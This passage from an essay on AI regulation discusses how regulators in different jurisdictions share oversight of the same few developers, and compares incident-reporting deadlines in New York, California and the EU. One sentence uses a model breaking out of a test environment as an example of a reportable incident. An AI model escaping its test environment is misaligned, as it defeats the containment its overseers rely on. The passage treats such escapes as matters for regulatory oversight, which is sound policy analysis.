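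Regulators in different jurisdictions also affect one another's results, because they all supervise the same few developers. If OpenAI improves its test environments because of a question from EU regulators, people in Brazil and California become safer too, and their own regulators might get credit for work they didn't do.

Incidents that cause little harm are more frequent than seriously harmful ones and could be more informative. From January 2027, a developer whose model breaks out of a test environment may have to report the event to New York within 72 hours, to California within 15 days and to the EU "without undue delay", if it meets their definitions of a serious incident. Comparing what each regulator asked next, and how soon, would show more about the regulators than their founding laws do.
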